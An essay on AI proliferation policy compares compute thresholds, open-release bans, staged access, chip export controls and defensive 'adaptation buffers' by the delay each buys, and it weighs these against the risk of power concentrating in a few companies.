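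The most practical approach is probably to combine a compute threshold with an inexpensive benchmark test for any model a company plans to publish, then test the models that score well in more detail. This would add some cost for open developers, but it would catch efficient models before release.

### How much time each response could buy

Rules that identify a dangerous model do not settle what to do about it. The table compares the main options at the rates measured in 2026. The delays are rough estimates and cannot simply be added together.

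| Response | Extra delay before many people have the ability | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| An American ban on publishing leading models | None at present, up to 3 months if an American company would otherwise publish one | Fewer American open models |
| A worldwide ban that everyone obeys | 5 to 12 months for a group with $50 million, 18 to 42 months for one with $1 million | Loss of open research and independent access |
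| Staged access | About 4 months for browser exploits in 2026, possibly up to 6 more | Less revenue, and defenders outside the programme have to wait |
| Ending Chinese companies' use of rented chips abroad | About 2 months | Lost business and possible retaliation |
| Ending both rentals and distillation | 7 to 9 months | The same, plus less useful products for honest customers |
| Strengthening defences | None, but it makes use of the delay | Money and skilled staff |

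**Restricting open release.** An American ban on open release would do little now, because Chinese companies publish most of the leading open models. Meta's decision to keep Muse Spark closed set open models back by three months at most. A worldwide ban would delay the spread of capabilities much longer, because every group would have to train its own model. If an ability first cost $500 million to reach, a group with $50 million could afford it after 11 to 18 months, and a group with $1 million after two to four years. The table subtracts the roughly six months by which open-weight models currently lag behind closed ones.

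Those figures assume that nobody cheats, and a single published model would end the delay. Suleyman told 80,000 Hours that he agreed with a critic who compared such a ban to stopping the rain by catching it in your hands. A narrower rule could let companies publish models after filtering hazardous biology out of the training data. That would preserve most of the benefits of open release, but it would not help prevent hacking, which relies on ordinary programming skill.

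**Staged access.** Anthropic limited who could use Mythos Preview, which kept attackers from trying to get around the model's safeguards during the four months before GLM 5.3 came out. Restricting access also gives trailing developers fewer outputs to copy. ChinaTalk argues that American delays would hold back Chinese developers too. If so, six more months of restriction could postpone an open equivalent by up to six months, though the delay would probably be shorter because trailing developers also make progress of their own.

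**Chip controls.** Scharre projected that a country cut off from all new chips would face a tenfold cost penalty by 2027. It would fall two to three years behind the frontier but eventually match each older frontier model as methods improved. China's measured lag is well under a year. Scharre assumed perfect enforcement, whereas Chinese companies have smuggled chips, rented them abroad and copied American models.

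Each further restriction has a smaller effect under the lag formula. If effective compute grows 13-fold a year, halving a follower's compute adds ln 2 / ln 13 ≈ 0.27 years, or about three months, to its lag. Losing foreign rentals, which make up about a third of China's expected compute in 2027, would add just under two months.

In 2023, Suleyman thought the weaker chips that Nvidia could still sell to China slowed Chinese developers by only 30 to 50%, because they could buy more chips to compensate. He expected losing access to the next generation of chips to hurt them much more. But he also called the export controls "a declaration of economic war" and predicted further retaliation.

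One weakness of chip controls is that they do not affect models that are already public. Scharre warned in 2024 that Chinese laboratories could avoid the controls by downloading American open models. Now Americans are downloading Chinese open models.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that governments should focus on strengthening defences before each dangerous capability spreads. She calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". Permanent containment becomes more intrusive as training costs fall. Preventing training runs of 10²⁴ FLOP, for example, would require monitoring clusters of 1,000 chips, which many companies and universities can afford.

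Her approach fits the evidence on hacking. Four to ten months is long enough to fix many browser flaws, if companies start as soon as they have access to the closed model. It is too short to replace old factory equipment or build new vaccine plants. For biology, governments would have to start before any model shows the ability, for example by requiring every DNA supplier to screen its orders. These measures are useful even if the forecasts are wrong, and a few months' delay gives defenders time to carry them out.

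### Who would control the strongest models

Every restriction on access to a capability leaves it with those who already have it. Suleyman considered the concentration of power as bad as its proliferation, and the economics already favour concentration. Scharre expected rising costs to produce an oligopoly at the frontier, and the $8–10 billion price of a training run with 1,000 times the compute in 2028 would exclude nearly everyone. Rules can add to this concentration. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, warns that powerful companies could shape regulation in their own favour.

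Supporters of open release argue that it gives everyone else some independence. Academics can't afford to train large models, so they need published ones to study how such systems work and fail. Businesses outside the United States saw in June 2026 that Washington could cut off a model they relied on. Suleyman acknowledged that open source had been "the engine of progress in the past" and that people had good reason to be angry at a rich company's founder for wanting limits.

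They also ask, as Suleyman did about Llama 2, how much risk a published model adds to what attackers can already do. In 2023 a determined attacker gained little from an open chatbot, but would gain much more from GLM 5.3. The case for delaying an open release is strongest just after a closed model has shown a new ability, before defenders have had time to respond. The case weakens once they have responded, and a permanent ban would then protect the leading companies more than the public.

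Open release doesn't remove the imbalance either. A company with hundreds of thousands of chips can run far more copies of a published model than other users can, and it usually has a better model of its own, so the largest developers still need oversight.

Suleyman's experience suggests that AI companies will not regulate themselves well. He told 80,000 Hours that he had spent two years helping to set up an ethics board at Google with nine independent members. The board had no legal power to block a technology and could examine only what the company chose to show it. It collapsed within a week of its announcement, after protests over one member's views.

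Compute thresholds are better suited to this problem than to proliferation. A small group can use efficient methods to stay below 10²⁶ FLOP, but a company that wants the most powerful model in the world will almost certainly exceed it.
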